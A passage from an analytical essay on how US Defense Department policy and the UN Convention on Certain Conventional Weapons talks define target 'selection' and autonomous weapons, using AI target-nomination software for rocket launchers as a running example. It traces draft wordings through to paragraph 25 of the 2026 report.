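The Department's main categories depend on whether the weapon or its operator selects the target. A weapon that can select and engage targets after activation is autonomous, while one that only engages targets an operator has selected is semi-autonomous. As under the ICRC's definition, supervision doesn't affect whether a weapon is autonomous, so a missile battery that struck every listed vehicle unless the officer objected in time would be an operator-supervised autonomous weapon.

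The entries apply different tests, though. A weapon is autonomous if it *can* select and engage targets without further intervention, but semi-autonomous if its users *intend* it to engage only what an operator has selected. Some weapons could meet both definitions. Just Security gives the example of the US company Anduril's Altius drones, which can reportedly carry out a whole mission alone, although the company's chief executive said in 2023 that operators still make the final decision on each engagement. The department settles such cases by intention, treating a weapon as purely semi-autonomous if nobody intends it to work as an autonomous weapon in any of its modes.

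The category affects which approvals a weapon needs. Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this review, as are some autonomous ones, including supervised systems that protect crewed ships and bases from incoming missiles. If a programmer changed the nomination software to send every match above 0.95 directly to the battery, a semi-autonomous system would become autonomous, and the force would need senior approval for the change.

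All of this assumes that the software is part of a weapon system. The 2023 edition excludes systems that are not weapon systems, so a program that sends a list to an officer's screen, with no link to any weapon, is neither autonomous nor semi-autonomous under the directive. The boundary of a weapon system is less clear. Sari quotes a US Army regulation that includes both the weapon and the components "required for its operation". Nomination software is arguably required if a battery can fire only at entries on the software's list, but not if the battery accepts coordinates from anyone.

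Some analysts think this boundary is now in the wrong place. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, argues that the military's working definition is "still anchored to the effector", the part that delivers the force, and should extend to software that selects targets and directs force. An article in Just Security similarly predicts that autonomy will increasingly sit in networks that connect many weapons. Both make a good case for rules on such software. But a program that only proposes targets wouldn't become an autonomous weapon if the department drew the boundary more widely, because the officer would still select the targets within the larger system.

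### What the machine may do by itself

Under the department's definition, a weapon can still count as semi-autonomous if a machine acquires, tracks and identifies potential targets, cues them to operators, prioritizes selected targets, times the shot, or guides a munition in its last seconds of flight. The department says this list is not exhaustive, but the operator must retain the decision to select targets.

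Most of what nomination software does is clearly covered there. Detecting objects in drone video is part of acquiring them, matching them against a target profile is identifying them, and showing forty of the objects to an officer is cueing.

Ranking is difficult to classify because the entry allows "prioritizing selected targets", but the software ranks its 150 matches before anyone has selected any of them. The department calls the targets that a machine identifies and cues "potential" and those it prioritizes "selected". Read literally, the entry allows a machine to rank targets that have already been selected, but doesn't mention ranking candidates.

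That gap doesn't make the ranking a form of selection. The list is open-ended, and sorting candidates could be a way of cueing them. The cut-off after fortieth place does more than cue, since it hides 110 matches from the officer, but leaving a vehicle out doesn't determine that anyone will engage it. The department defines selection only by the targets that go forward. If selecting means narrowing a large pool to a few, most of the narrowing happens in steps that the department doesn't count as selection.

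Software is plainly allowed to rank targets *after* approval, yet this can look even more like choosing. Suppose the battery has only 20 missiles for the 36 vehicles that the officer approved, and fires at them in the order the software ranks them until it runs out. The system is semi-autonomous because an operator selected every vehicle that gets hit. But the software's ranking determined which 20 of the 36 those were, and in ordinary English that is also selecting.

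### Three ways to approve the same targets

Now suppose the software and the battery do form one weapon system, and the officer can approve the 40 proposed targets in different ways.

If the officer opens each entry and approves or rejects it, the system is clearly semi-autonomous, because the battery engages individual targets that an operator has selected.

The officer could instead approve the whole list with one click. The system would still be semi-autonomous, because forty known launchers at known locations are individual targets, and the department doesn't require an operator to select them one at a time. The launchers might also count as a specific target group, which would make the system semi-autonomous too, but this is less certain. The department's examples of such groups are a particular flight of aircraft, a formation of tanks and a flotilla of vessels, all of which move or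 fight together. Forty launchers scattered across a district may have nothing in common except that the software listed them.

Approving everything at once can still change what gets hit. If 16 of the 40 vehicles are not launchers, one click sends missiles at those too. At least some of these strikes are what the department calls "unintended engagements", meaning the use of force against objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target. An officer who meant to destroy launchers, for example, did not intend to hit a truck carrying pipes. Reducing such engagements is one of the directive's stated purposes, but how many occur does not affect which category the weapon belongs to.

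The system is autonomous if the officer instead orders it to find and strike "all launchers in this valley." The 2023 glossary excludes "a general class of targets or a specific type of target" from the meaning of a specific target group. The officer has chosen a type and a place, and the system determines which vehicles qualify. It doesn't matter which component does the matching. If the server finds nine launchers and passes their coordinates to the battery without human review, the system has selected and engaged nine targets, even though each missile only flies to the coordinates it was given.

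The same words could also be an order for a semi-autonomous weapon. An officer looking at nine marked vehicles on a screen might say "all launchers in this valley" and mean those nine. The group is then fixed when the officer speaks, and doesn't include a tenth launcher that drives in an hour later. The 2012 glossary didn't define "specific target group", so a commander could more easily have argued then that the launchers in a single valley were one.

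Specifying which targets belong to a group works only while the machine can tell them apart from everything else. A Just Security article gives the example of a brigade that sends a swarm of drones against a particular tank formation, which a reconnaissance aircraft spotted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. The formation was a specific target group when the brigade launched the swarm, but the directive doesn't settle whether the drones may now hunt for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation.

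The answer should depend on how the drones find the tanks. If a sensor has followed each tank since the launch, the drones are pursuing the objects that the commander selected. If the drones lost the tanks and are searching again for anything that matches a tank's profile, they cannot distinguish the original ten from an eleventh that was never in the formation. In practice they are then attacking a type of target within an area, which is not a specific target group under the glossary's definition. The department sets no limit on how old the selection may be or how far the group may spread. The same difficulty arises in the UN talks, which use a similar phrase.

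The 2012 edition required semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms to be designed so that, if they lost communications, they would not select and engage targets that an authorized operator had not already selected. The 2023 edition contains no such rule. If users intend a weapon to keep selecting targets after it loses communications, it would still count as autonomous, so the senior review covers part of the gap left by the missing rule.

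### What the United States told the UN talks

*Implementing International Humanitarian Law in the Use of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2019), a US paper for the UN talks, applies these ideas to three scenarios, which the United States repeated in a commentary (United States, 2020). In one, an operator identifies an enemy air-defence system and fires a missile that recognizes the system's emissions and homes in on it. In another, a commander activates a weapon that selects and engages specific targets the commander did not know of when activating it, such as incoming rockets.

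Nomination software belongs in the remaining scenario, where sensors and computers assess a potential target and the operator weighs their assessment alongside other information before deciding whether to strike. The United States added that these sensors and computers could be separate from the weapon, and gave the example of counter-battery radar, which locates the source of incoming shells so that artillery can fire back.

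The paper also discusses when an operator may lawfully rely on an automated assessment that something is a military objective. Relevant factors include how often the machine mistakes civilian objects for military ones, how much weight the operator gives its output compared with other evidence, and how urgent the decision is. Reliance would seem reasonable if the machine very rarely produced false positives, intelligence reports supported its assessment and combat was under way, but unreasonable if false positives were common, the operator had time to check and the surroundings contradicted the assessment.

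However, a "rate of false positives" can mean either the share of non-targets that a machine flags, known as the false-alarm rate, or the share of its matches that are wrong. In the rocket-launcher example, the first was about 3% and the second was 40%. The paper's wording, about how well a machine avoids "mischaracterizing civilian objects", suggests the false-alarm rate, but an officer deciding whether to approve a particular match needs to know what share of matches are wrong.

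In September 2025 the United States submitted another working paper, *The Autonomy Aspect of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*. According to the passage Sari quotes, such a system, once activated, can "initiate and execute all actions necessary to engage the target" without any operator intervention. Nomination software does not meet this description because it does not initiate an engagement, though it may do most of the work of finding a target.

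The 2025 paper also covers lock-on-after-launch missiles, whose seekers find the target only once the missile is in flight. According to the paper, an operator generally fires one when they expect it to find and lock on to the intended target. The United States argued for excluding such weapons from the UN's characterization of lethal autonomous weapons.

Directive 3000.09 treats these missiles as semi-autonomous on the same grounds. Operators rely on tactics and procedures to "maximize the probability" that only targets they have selected will be in the seeker's view when it switches on. Selecting a target therefore means having good reason to expect that the missile will find it, and the missile may instead hit a similar vehicle that drives into view at the wrong moment. Sari adds that if the crew widens the search so that the seeker may lock on to any member of a class, the weapon begins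 to resemble an autonomous one, although the missile itself is unchanged.

With these missiles, the operator selects a target and the machine then finds it. Nomination software finds the target before the operator selects it. The department attributes the selection to the operator in both cases, which is consistent with treating selection as the determination to engage, regardless of when the machine finds the target.

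US officials have not always kept to that usage, and they easily slip into using "select" to mean "find the right one", despite having a glossary. In 2019 the United States described a homing missile's autonomous function as "selecting and engaging the correct targets", even though the operator had already chosen the target. In 2024 it listed lock-on-after-launch weapons among those that "can select and engage targets", which, taken literally, would make them autonomous under its own directive. These papers made legal arguments about whether people may rely on such weapons, so the lapses don't show that the department has changed its definition.

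### When the approval is only a button

The glossary doesn't specify how much thought selecting a target requires. A manufacturer could therefore keep a weapon out of the autonomous category, and away from senior review, by adding an approval button. For example, two batteries might run identical software that lists 40 vehicles as targets. One fires at all 40 by itself, while the other fires only after an officer approves them, which the officer does in eighty seconds without opening an entry. The second battery is semi-autonomous, though the officer has contributed almost nothing to the choice of targets.

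The United States replies that the category was never meant to guarantee good judgment. A separate policy in the directive requires designers of both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The United States told the UN in 2024 that an operator who only reflexively presses a button to approve a weapon's recommended strikes exercises "little, if any, judgment", even with control over every aspect of the weapon. It also argued that automation can improve judgment by freeing people from basic tasks, and that the appropriate level of judgment varies with the weapon and the situation. For example, a Phalanx gun can hit an incoming missile faster and more accurately than a human gunner, so less human involvement may be better in that case.

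The Department's policy requiring "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" counters the charge that the United States regards any press of a button as adequate. It doesn't change the classification, because under the glossary an officer who approves 40 targets in 80 seconds has still selected them. The policy also covers how much attention an approval needs, but its standard of "appropriate" is deliberately flexible.

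The policy is also harder to enforce for semi-autonomous weapons. Before an autonomous weapon is fielded, senior officials must verify that its interface, training and procedures have been shown to allow appropriate judgment. Semi-autonomous weapons don't go through that review. The military services still have to test them, review their legality and certify that operators have been trained to exercise judgment. But no official outside the ordinary acquisition process has to check whether the operator's approval step works, even though that step can be what classifies a weapon as semi-autonomous when the approval is only nominal.

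Nomination software that is not part of a weapon system also falls outside this policy. The department's 2020 AI Ethical Principles cover it and require personnel to exercise "appropriate levels of judgment and care" in developing and using AI. These principles apply equally to software that schedules truck repairs, and they do not set a specific standard for approving targets.

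## How the UN autonomous weapons talks separated identifying from selecting

The ICRC has written that a sentry gun selects a person whom nobody has yet decided to shoot, while the US Department of Defense uses "select" only for the decision to engage. Both took part in the Geneva talks, where governments had to agree on a single wording. The Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) meets under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts particular kinds of weapon. The group adopts texts by consensus, so one delegation can hold up a text by objecting to a single verb.

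From 2024 the Group worked on a "rolling text", a draft that its Chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, revised repeatedly. Sari tracks the wording across the revisions. Delegations debated whether "identify" should be a separate function, and whether "and" or "or" should join it to the others. Identifying is the function that the program in the rocket-launcher example most clearly performs, so these changes affected how close the program came to being covered.

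The table shows how each wording applies to that program alone, and then to the program linked to a missile battery that fires only at vehicles the officer has approved.

| Date | Functions | Program alone | Program and battery, with officer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | "identification, selection or engagement" | Has a listed characteristic, but is not a weapon | Has a listed characteristic |
| August 2024 | Identify, select and engage, or support these tasks | Covered, on a literal reading | Covered, on a literal reading |
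| November 2024 | "identify and/or select, and engage" | Not covered | Open to dispute |
| May 2025 | "select and engage" | Not covered | Not covered |
| December 2025 onwards | Identify, select and engage | Not covered | Not covered |

### Three functions joined by "or"

Some delegations drew the distinction before the Group wrote it into any document. In 2018 the United Kingdom argued that a system like the Phalanx ship-defence gun can detect a target from parameters a person has set, but cannot both detect and select one by its own reasoning. On that view, automating detection is feasible and fairly harmless, and concerns begin with selection. The UK was interpreting selection narrowly, since the ICRC counts the same gun as an autonomous weapon.

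In 2019 the Group agreed its first formal conclusion on the subject, which listed autonomy "in the identification, selection or engagement of a target" among the essential characteristics of these weapons. This wording separated identification from selection, while the ICRC's working definition at the time still treated it as part of selection.

The "or" in the 2019 wording matters more than the extra noun, because it means a system needs only one of the functions, whereas "and" would require all of them. Nomination software identifies targets without help, so under that wording it had one of the essential characteristics whether or not it also selected anything.

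Having one of the characteristics the Group listed didn't make the software an autonomous weapon, because the list wasn't a definition. The Group was also discussing weapon systems, and a program on a server isn't one. The most anyone could fairly conclude in 2019 was that automated identification was a proper subject for the talks.

Governments repeated the three functions for the next few years without settling whether to list them together or as alternatives. Nine states, among them Austria, Brazil and Germany, used the phrase "identification, selection and engagement". In 2023, seven others, including the United States and the United Kingdom, proposed draft articles that listed the functions together in the preamble but as alternatives in article 2. A September 2021 paper by the then Chair had left out identification and defined the weapons by "selecting and engaging to apply force against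 targets". Nomination software would not have met that definition because it applies no force.

### The clause about support

The rolling text of 28 August 2024 contained the Group's first provisionally agreed characterization. It covered systems able to identify, select and engage targets, and systems that "support the accomplishment of these tasks".

No later draft came as close to covering nomination software. The program in the example supports identification by finding the launchers, and arguably supports selection by ranking them. On a literal reading, it would therefore have been a lethal autonomous weapon system even though it ran on a server with no weapon attached.

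Read literally, the clause would also have covered satellite navigation and software that gives a gunner the wind direction, since both support engaging a target. The clause fits badly with the usual idea of an autonomous weapon as one that acts without human intervention, because a tool can support a person only if that person is doing something. People who want rules for targeting software have a good case, but calling all of it a weapon is a clumsy way to get them.

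The Chair's next version, dated 8 November 2024, omitted the clause. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, notes that some people still think the Group should deal with decision-support software, because the Group's mandate extends to "emerging technologies in the area of" autonomous weapons. But SIPRI also judged that the rolling text, as it stood when SIPRI wrote, would not cover such software.

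### "And/or"

In place of the support clause, the November draft had "identify and/or select, and engage". Engaging stands outside the "and/or", so the logic is

(identify or select) and engage.

To count as an autonomous weapon in the UN talks, a system had to engage targets and also identify them, select them or do both, all without human intervention. A program with no weapon did not qualify.

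The program is harder to classify once it is linked to a battery. It identifies the launchers unaided, the officer approves 36 of them, and the battery then launches and guides its missiles unaided. If the officer's approval is the act of selecting, as the Pentagon's glossary implies, then the combined system didn't select the targets. It arguably still met the draft's definition, which required a machine to identify and engage targets but not to select them.

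Following the ICRC's sentry gun example leads to the opposite result. The program had then already selected the vehicles, so the officer's approval was a human step in the engagement, and the system did not count as an autonomous weapon under this draft. The narrower idea of selecting therefore produced the wider class of autonomous weapons, which might have included many systems that the Pentagon calls semi-autonomous.

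Most delegations would probably have read the draft as excluding systems that needed human approval, because it covered only systems working without human intervention, and approval is an intervention whatever it is called. But this reading depends entirely on the phrase about intervention, and a state that wanted a wider definition could have argued that nobody intervened in either of the functions that counted.

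When the Group met again in March 2025, the delegations that wanted a plain "and" cited the 2019 conclusion as their authority, although, as Sari points out, that conclusion uses "or".

### One verb fewer, then one more

On 12 May 2025 the Chair removed "identify", leaving a system that can "select and engage a target". The Chair explained that identification normally has to come before selection, and that "select" in this text included it.

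Nomination software that requires an officer's approval falls outside the definition whether or not nominating a target counts as selecting it. Either the approval is the selection, so the machine doesn't select, or the program selects and the officer intervenes before the engagement. The talks didn't settle which description is right. "Included" could mean that identifying is one part of selecting or that identifying is enough to count as selecting, and the Chair's explanation is consistent with both.

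The Group argued about this in September 2025. Many delegations preferred the shorter formula, which leaves out "identify", because they thought it covered more weapons and left fewer loopholes. When "and" joins the functions, a weapon must perform all of them to meet the definition, so each added function can exclude some weapons. If "identify" were a separate requirement, a force whose intelligence staff wrote the target profile could argue that the staff did the identifying when they described what a rocket launcher looks like, and that its weapon only selects and engages. If that argument worked, hardly any weapon would meet the definition, because people write or train every profile.

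Other delegations answered that identification and selection "represent two distinct phases in the targeting process". They feared that merging the two would make it harder to distinguish autonomous weapons from systems the Group had never meant to discuss.

The ICRC suggested restoring "identify", defining it, and adding a sentence to close the loophole. It defined identification as the process in which a system "scans an environment for potential targets" and matches the people or objects it finds against a target profile set in advance.

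The program in the example does almost exactly this when it searches drone video of a district for vehicles that match a launcher's profile. If the definition had survived, nomination software would clearly have performed one of the three functions. "Select" would then have needed a further meaning, such as choosing one match over another or committing to attack it. But with "and" joining the verbs, a system would have had to perform all three functions, so the program would still have fallen outside the definition of an autonomous weapon because it had no weapon.

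Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*, a civil-society archive of the talks, lists revised versions of this part of the text for both 3 and 4 September. The 3 September version still had two verbs, and the one delegations discussed on 5 September had three, along with the ICRC's definition.

In the 5 September text, the sentence meant to close the loophole kept a weapon within the definition even if a human operator had set "the target(s) that the system is programmed to select and engage". Even if a person had named the exact tank to be hit, that alone would not have taken the missile out of the definition. The officer's approval of 36 vehicles would not by itself have excluded the linked system either, so its exclusion would again have depended on the general words about human intervention.

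### Who sets the target

The next version, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) of 18 December, kept the three verbs but dropped the definition of identification. It now officially treated "identify" and "select" as different functions but defined neither. Arguments over what each term means have continued since.

The December draft also removed part of the sentence on targets. A system still counted if a human operator "sets the parameters of the target(s)", but the text no longer covered cases where the operator sets the target itself. A staff sets parameters when, for example, it asks for truck-mounted launchers of a certain length. The Chair's summary of the following session explained that the sentence was meant to keep the new verb from narrowing the definition too far.

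The December draft included a request that states prevent and mitigate automation bias, but this applied only to lethal autonomous weapon systems. A system that nominates targets falls outside that category because an officer approves its suggestions. The measure therefore would not have covered an officer who approves forty suggestions in a few minutes, even though that officer is clearly at risk of automation bias.

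In March 2026 supporters of "identify" welcomed its return because they thought it described the targeting cycle more accurately and fitted better with the legal duty to distinguish military targets from civilians. Others complained that the sentence on parameters could now cover ordinary fire-and-forget and homing missiles, whose seekers also match objects against stored characteristics. The Chair responded on 5 March by excluding cases in which people had chosen "the specific target(s)". Six months earlier, the draft definition had still covered weapons whose targets a human had named.

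The draft of 5 June 2026 addressed both ideas in one sub-paragraph. A system remains covered even if a human designs, programs or otherwise determines "a set of potential targets or characteristics thereof", but it is not covered if the people who plan, decide on or carry out the attack "determine" which specific target or group of targets it will engage.

An order to strike every launcher in a valley sets a category of target, so the weapon remains covered by the definition. An officer who approves the seventeenth vehicle on a list has determined a specific target, so the system that then strikes that vehicle falls outside the definition. The drafters also counted only decisions by people planning or carrying out the attack. An engineer who trained the classifier two years earlier helped determine the characteristics of targets, but that work doesn't take the system out of the definition.

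This is a better test for nomination software than the list of verbs, because nobody has to decide whether ranking vehicles counts as selecting them. It depends on what the people responsible for the attack decided and what they left to the machine. Sari argues more generally that how the operator and the system divide the work should matter more than the connectors between the functions. The difficulty is now in the word "determine", which can cover anything from studying a target folder for an hour to tapping a screen.

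### Paragraph 25

In July, the Chair turned the June text into a draft report, and the text's characterization became paragraph 25. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), written for the last session, the ICRC called the paragraph "workable and principled" and urged states not to reduce its scope. The ICRC was less happy with other parts of the report, which contained no ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

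The Group adopted the report on 4 September 2026. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists it as CCW/GGE.1/2026/3. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, EJIL: Talk!, 2026) quotes the opening of paragraph 25, which has four elements.

| Element | Wording | The example, with the officer approving strikes |
|---|---|---|
| Make-up | "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together" | The program alone has no weapon; joined to the battery, it qualifies |
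| Functions | "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" | The program identifies and the battery engages; who selects depends on the meaning of the word |
| Effect | "in a way that results in loss of life" | The missiles can kill a launcher's crew |
| Human role | "without intervention by a human being operating the system" | The officer intervenes before every strike |

The program alone does not meet the definition because it has no weapon. The linked system does not meet it either, provided that it can't fire without an officer. The exclusion for specific targets also applies to the linked system.

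The proviso is there because of the word "capable". Before the adoption, the Chair read out several understandings on which the Group had proceeded. According to the United Nations' automatic transcript, which is not an official record, the Chair said that the characterization depends on what a system can do, not on its primary function or the purpose it was designed for. Some delegations had proposed wording about purpose or primary function, but the Group had not adopted it. Ireland had warned that a reference to design would open another loophole.

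This differs from US policy, which classifies such weapons by what their users intend. Suppose the battery's software has an automatic mode that fires at every match above 0.95, but the force keeps it switched off and doesn't plan to use it. The Pentagon could treat the battery as semi-autonomous. Under paragraph 25, the battery would count as autonomous because it is capable of identifying, selecting and engaging targets without intervention.

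But the exclusion for specific targets depends on what people do in a particular attack. When the officer approves all 36 vehicles, the personnel have determined the targets. That is a reason to exclude the system from the definition, but its dormant mode is a reason to include it. The Chair did not explain in the statement how the two fit together. A state reviewing such a battery before buying it can't know how every future attack will go, so the cautious course is to review it as an autonomous weapon.

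The test is workable only if capability means what a system can do as built. A programmer could probably remove the approval step from almost any networked system in an afternoon. If that possibility were enough, every nomination program linked to a weapon would already be part of a lethal autonomous weapon system, and the words about human intervention would exclude very little.

Sari sees a different risk, that the wording, read literally, might cover sensors and analytical software simply because they can help identify a target. States might then have to give them the legal review that Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires for new weapons. The adopted phrase "operating together" is also looser than "functionally integrated", which it replaced, although the Chair maintained that the meaning was the same.

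His warning is fair for legal reviews, but it doesn't show that nomination software is an autonomous weapon. Paragraph 25 attributes the capability to the combination, not to each component. A program that only finds launchers becomes part of an autonomous weapon when the combination can complete the sequence without a person.

The words about loss of life were added late and change little here. At the end of August, South Korea asked for a reference to lethal force in the opening of the paragraph. Panama and Ireland objected, and New Zealand was wary. The Chair recorded an understanding that "is capable of" also applies to the manner of engagement. A battery that destroys only empty launchers is therefore still covered if it could kill their crews.

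### A specific group, or a group of specific targets

The June draft excluded systems when people had determined "the specific target or group of targets". The wording left unclear whether "specific" also applied to the group. In August the Chair suggested repeating the word, so that the second part would read "specific group of targets".

Several delegations wanted to change "specific group of targets" to "group of specific targets", according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the meeting on the afternoon of 31 August. Panama backed the ICRC's preference for the second wording, Colombia could accept it, and New Zealand thought the change might help. Bangladesh, which gave the fullest reasons, argued that a "specific group of targets" could let the system find individual targets within a broader category, while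 a "group of specific targets" would make it clear that a human had determined each one.

Suppose a commander sends drones against a particular convoy of twelve vehicles. The Chair's wording would exclude the system because the convoy is a specific group, even if the drones identify which vehicles belong to it. Under the rival wording, the commander would need to have determined each of the twelve vehicles individually. If a thirteenth vehicle joined the convoy later, a strike on it would hit a target that no person had determined.

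South Korea thought the adjective would be redundant in the new position. Spain thought the Chair's addition contributed nothing, because "specific" already applied to the whole phrase, but it could accept the repetition if the word stayed where the Chair had put it. Germany thought the Chair's addition might make the text more precise, and also wanted the characterization to be broad.

The Chair's word order prevailed. On 4 September, again according to the automatic transcript, the Chair recorded an understanding that the phrase refers to a grouping that the personnel "have themselves determined", such as a particular formation they have identified. Under it, a category or class within which the system determines which objects to engage does not exclude the system. The understanding is close to the Pentagon's definition of a specific target group.

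The understanding resolves most of Bangladesh's concern, because under it a category can't count as a group. It doesn't fully resolve the convoy case, in which people determine the formation and the machine determines its members. The understanding is also not part of the paragraph itself, so a government that dislikes it may say that it agreed only to the paragraph's text.

Neither word order resolves the case of a list of forty launchers. If the officer examines every entry, each vehicle is a specific target under either version. If the officer approves the whole list with one click, the targets are specific enough, since each has its own image and location, but the software compiled the list. Supporters of both wordings assumed that a human made the determination and argued only about what that person had to determine.

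### Assessments that age

Brazil had a different objection to the exclusion and proposed extending the sentence so that the determination of targets would relate to the moment and circumstances of the attack. Ireland explained the concern in the same meeting, saying that the operator's original assessment becomes less reliable the longer a system operates and the further it travels. Ireland thought that problematic weapons could "slip under the radar" without some limit. Panama and Nigeria supported Brazil's idea, New Zealand thought it could be useful, and Germany was interested but thought the wording might need work.

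Delay affects nomination software as much as it affects a missile. Suppose the officer approves 36 vehicles at noon and the battery fires at four o'clock. If one vehicle in ten leaves its position every hour, the share still in place after four hours is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.66

or about 24 of the 36. Missiles that fly to fixed coordinates will strike empty ground in the other 12 places, or whatever has parked there since. Missiles with seekers may look for another object that matches the profile. At that point the machine is identifying targets afresh, much like the drones that lose a scattered tank formation and start searching for tanks.

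Without Brazil's addition, the force could say that the exclusion applied because its personnel had determined 36 specific targets at noon. The addition would arguably have ended the exclusion for any vehicle whose situation had since changed.

A simple exclusion has some merit. In the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines*, Sari argues that when a human operator preselects a target, the attacker can complete the legal duty to verify it before deploying the weapon. If so, a person has already done the work that is controversial to give to a machine. But the argument is much stronger for a bridge than for a truck, which can move, and stronger for a two-minute flight than for a search lasting several hours. Ireland and Brazil were right that a text with no reference to time treats these cases alike.

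In explaining the exclusion on 4 September, the Chair said who must determine the group and how a group differs from a category, but not how long a determination remains valid.

### No mandate for a treaty

States agreed on paragraph 25 but not on its purpose. Before the report's adoption, Turkey stated for the record that it regarded the characterization as descriptive and that the Group's work should not become the basis for a binding treaty.

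The same disagreement appeared at a preparatory meeting in September, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, another automatic transcript. The Chair presented recommendations from the Group that the treaty's members endorse the agreed elements at their Review Conference in November, without prejudice to later discussions, and decide by consensus how the work would continue. Austria complained that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes at the last minute, but it wanted the text to become the basis for negotiations at once. Russia welcomed the report, saw no convincing case for new restrictions and wanted the Group to remain a forum for discussion.

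The November 2026 Review Conference did not produce a mandate to negotiate a treaty, so it is still undecided whether any future instrument will be legally binding. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributed the lack of a mandate to American and Russian opposition.

Governments can also reopen the definition, because paragraph 25 is only a working characterization and, under sub-paragraph (c), is without prejudice to any future understanding. A state could propose bringing back the support clause or replacing an "and" with an "or".

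## Arguments over whether selection means identification or final choice

Paragraph 25 lists identifying, selecting and engaging as separate functions without defining any of them. Most people who debate what selecting covers hold one of three views. On the identification reading, selecting a target includes finding and classifying it, so a machine that does this has selected a target. On the final-choice reading, selecting is only the decision to attack a particular target. On the narrowing reading, selecting is the whole staged process that reduces many candidates to a few approved targets.

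The table applies each reading to the rocket-launcher example.

| Reading | What the software selected | What the officer selected |
|---|---|---|
| Identification, if detection is enough | 20,000 objects | Nothing further |
| Identification, if it takes a profile match | 150 vehicles | Nothing further |
| Final choice | Nothing | 36 vehicles |
| Narrowing | A large part of the selection of all 36 | A small part of the same selection |

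### "Identify" is no clearer than "select"

The identification reading depends on an agreed meaning of "identify", which delegations at the UN talks never reached. The United Nations' *2nd Meeting* (2025), an automatic transcript of a session on 3 March 2025, shows wide disagreement among them. The ICRC said that identifying meant drawing up a general target profile, or a list of potential targets, to put into a system, and that selecting meant matching a specific person or object against that profile or list. Six months later, the ICRC proposed a definition that called this matching "identification".

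A technical expert from Ukraine wanted to put "select" before "identify", arguing that a system first selects something and can then identify it as friend or enemy. The United States said a system must be able to identify a target both to select and to engage it, because the system has to perceive the target as an option and then locate it to direct force at it.

Some of these speakers used the same word for different steps. Sari finds five senses of "identify" in the UN debates, and nomination software performs only some of the tasks they describe.

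| Sense of "identify" | In the example | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting that something is there | Drawing boxes around 20,000 objects | The software |
| Confirming that this is the intended target | Recognising a vehicle that somebody had already chosen | Nobody, since nobody chose a vehicle before the search |
| Matching an object to a stored profile | Labelling 150 vehicles as rocket launchers | The software |
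| Building the profile beforehand | Deciding what counts as a launcher and labelling training images | Mostly people |
| Classifying the target in law | Judging that a vehicle is a lawful military objective | People |

Sari considers profile-matching the dominant sense now, and it also best describes what nomination software is for. This sense is easy to confuse with the legal one. For example, "rocket launcher" is a factual label, but an officer who knows that rocket launchers are military objectives may read the label as a legal conclusion.

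According to Sari, people necessarily build the target profile, because that work happens before deployment. This doesn't quite follow, since a neural network may have extracted the features itself. Sari nearly concedes this when he discusses the SPICE-250, an Israeli guided bomb that, according to its manufacturer, learns the characteristics of a target type before a strike. He writes that if the bomb adjusts its own profiles, it becomes hard to tell whether it is applying a legal classification that people made or remaking it.

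The Chair of the GGE also tried to sort out the meanings, in a background paper that Reaching Critical Will dates to 5 September 2025. The Chair acknowledged "multiple versions of identification" and, in a passage that Sari quotes, distinguished three types:

- Identification during development, before anyone activates the system.
- Identification after activation in a broad sense. This runs from finding new targets and determining whether they are legitimate, through matching general target types to specific objects, to recognising one intended target.
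- Identification after activation in a narrow sense, which is only the recognition of the intended target.

Nomination software does only one part of identification in the Chair's broad sense, which is matching a general description to particular vehicles. It doesn't determine whether the vehicles are legitimate targets, and in the example nobody gave it an intended vehicle to recognise. Saying that the software "identifies targets" in that sense may therefore seem to credit it with a legal judgement that it doesn't make.

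### The case for identification

Much of the case for the identification reading rests on the definition of a target. In both US and NATO doctrine, something can be a target before anyone decides to attack it. If so, selecting a target need only mean identifying it for consideration. On this reading, an officer who approves a vehicle from a list the software produced is deciding what to do about a target that the software has already selected.

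This reading also draws attention to the step where many errors arise. In the example, 60 of the 150 matches are not launchers. An officer who looks at the same blurred image as the classifier may be unable to correct these errors, and can't approve a vehicle that the software missed. Hayir similarly argues that intelligence functions are critical when engagement depends on them.

Many governments also wanted "select" to include identification because they feared that a separate verb would create loopholes. In March 2025 Brazil warned that a person could take part "very perfunctorily" in identification and so keep a weapon outside the definition. Brazil thought this would exclude almost all existing loitering weapons, which circle over an area until they find something to strike. The ICRC wanted the definition to cover a weapon even when people identify the type of target, because it thought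 the deciding factor was whether a human selects the specific target.

That is a good argument about how to write a definition, but weak evidence of what "select" means. Drafters can close the same gap in other ways, as the GGE did with its sentence about people who set the characteristics of targets. The weapons that worried Brazil also fire, so treating identification as part of selection keeps them inside the definition, but it doesn't bring in a program that only lists targets.

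If selection means identification, it is also hard to say how much identification is required. If detection is enough, every radar selects targets, and the software in the example selected 20,000, including 18,000 objects it did not classify as vehicles.

A definition of target selection that requires a profile match excludes a simple search radar but not a radar warning receiver. The receiver compares incoming signals with a library of known transmitters and shows the pilot what kind of radar is tracking the aircraft. The Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition, makes a similar comparison and then dives into the matching radar. If both systems select targets, target selection can't be what makes the Harpy worrying.

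The definition improves if it includes a purpose, so that a machine selects a target only when it matches an object to a profile *and puts it forward for attack*. The warning receiver then no longer selects targets, and neither does a vehicle classifier that a city uses to count lorries. Nomination software still does, but it selects only the 40 vehicles it put on the officer's screen, not the other 110 it matched.

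This is the most defensible version of the identification reading, but it covers more than identification. The classifier labelled all 150 matches as launchers. The ranking and the cut-off then separated 40 of them from the other 110, and those steps are closer to choosing than to recognising.

### The case for final choice

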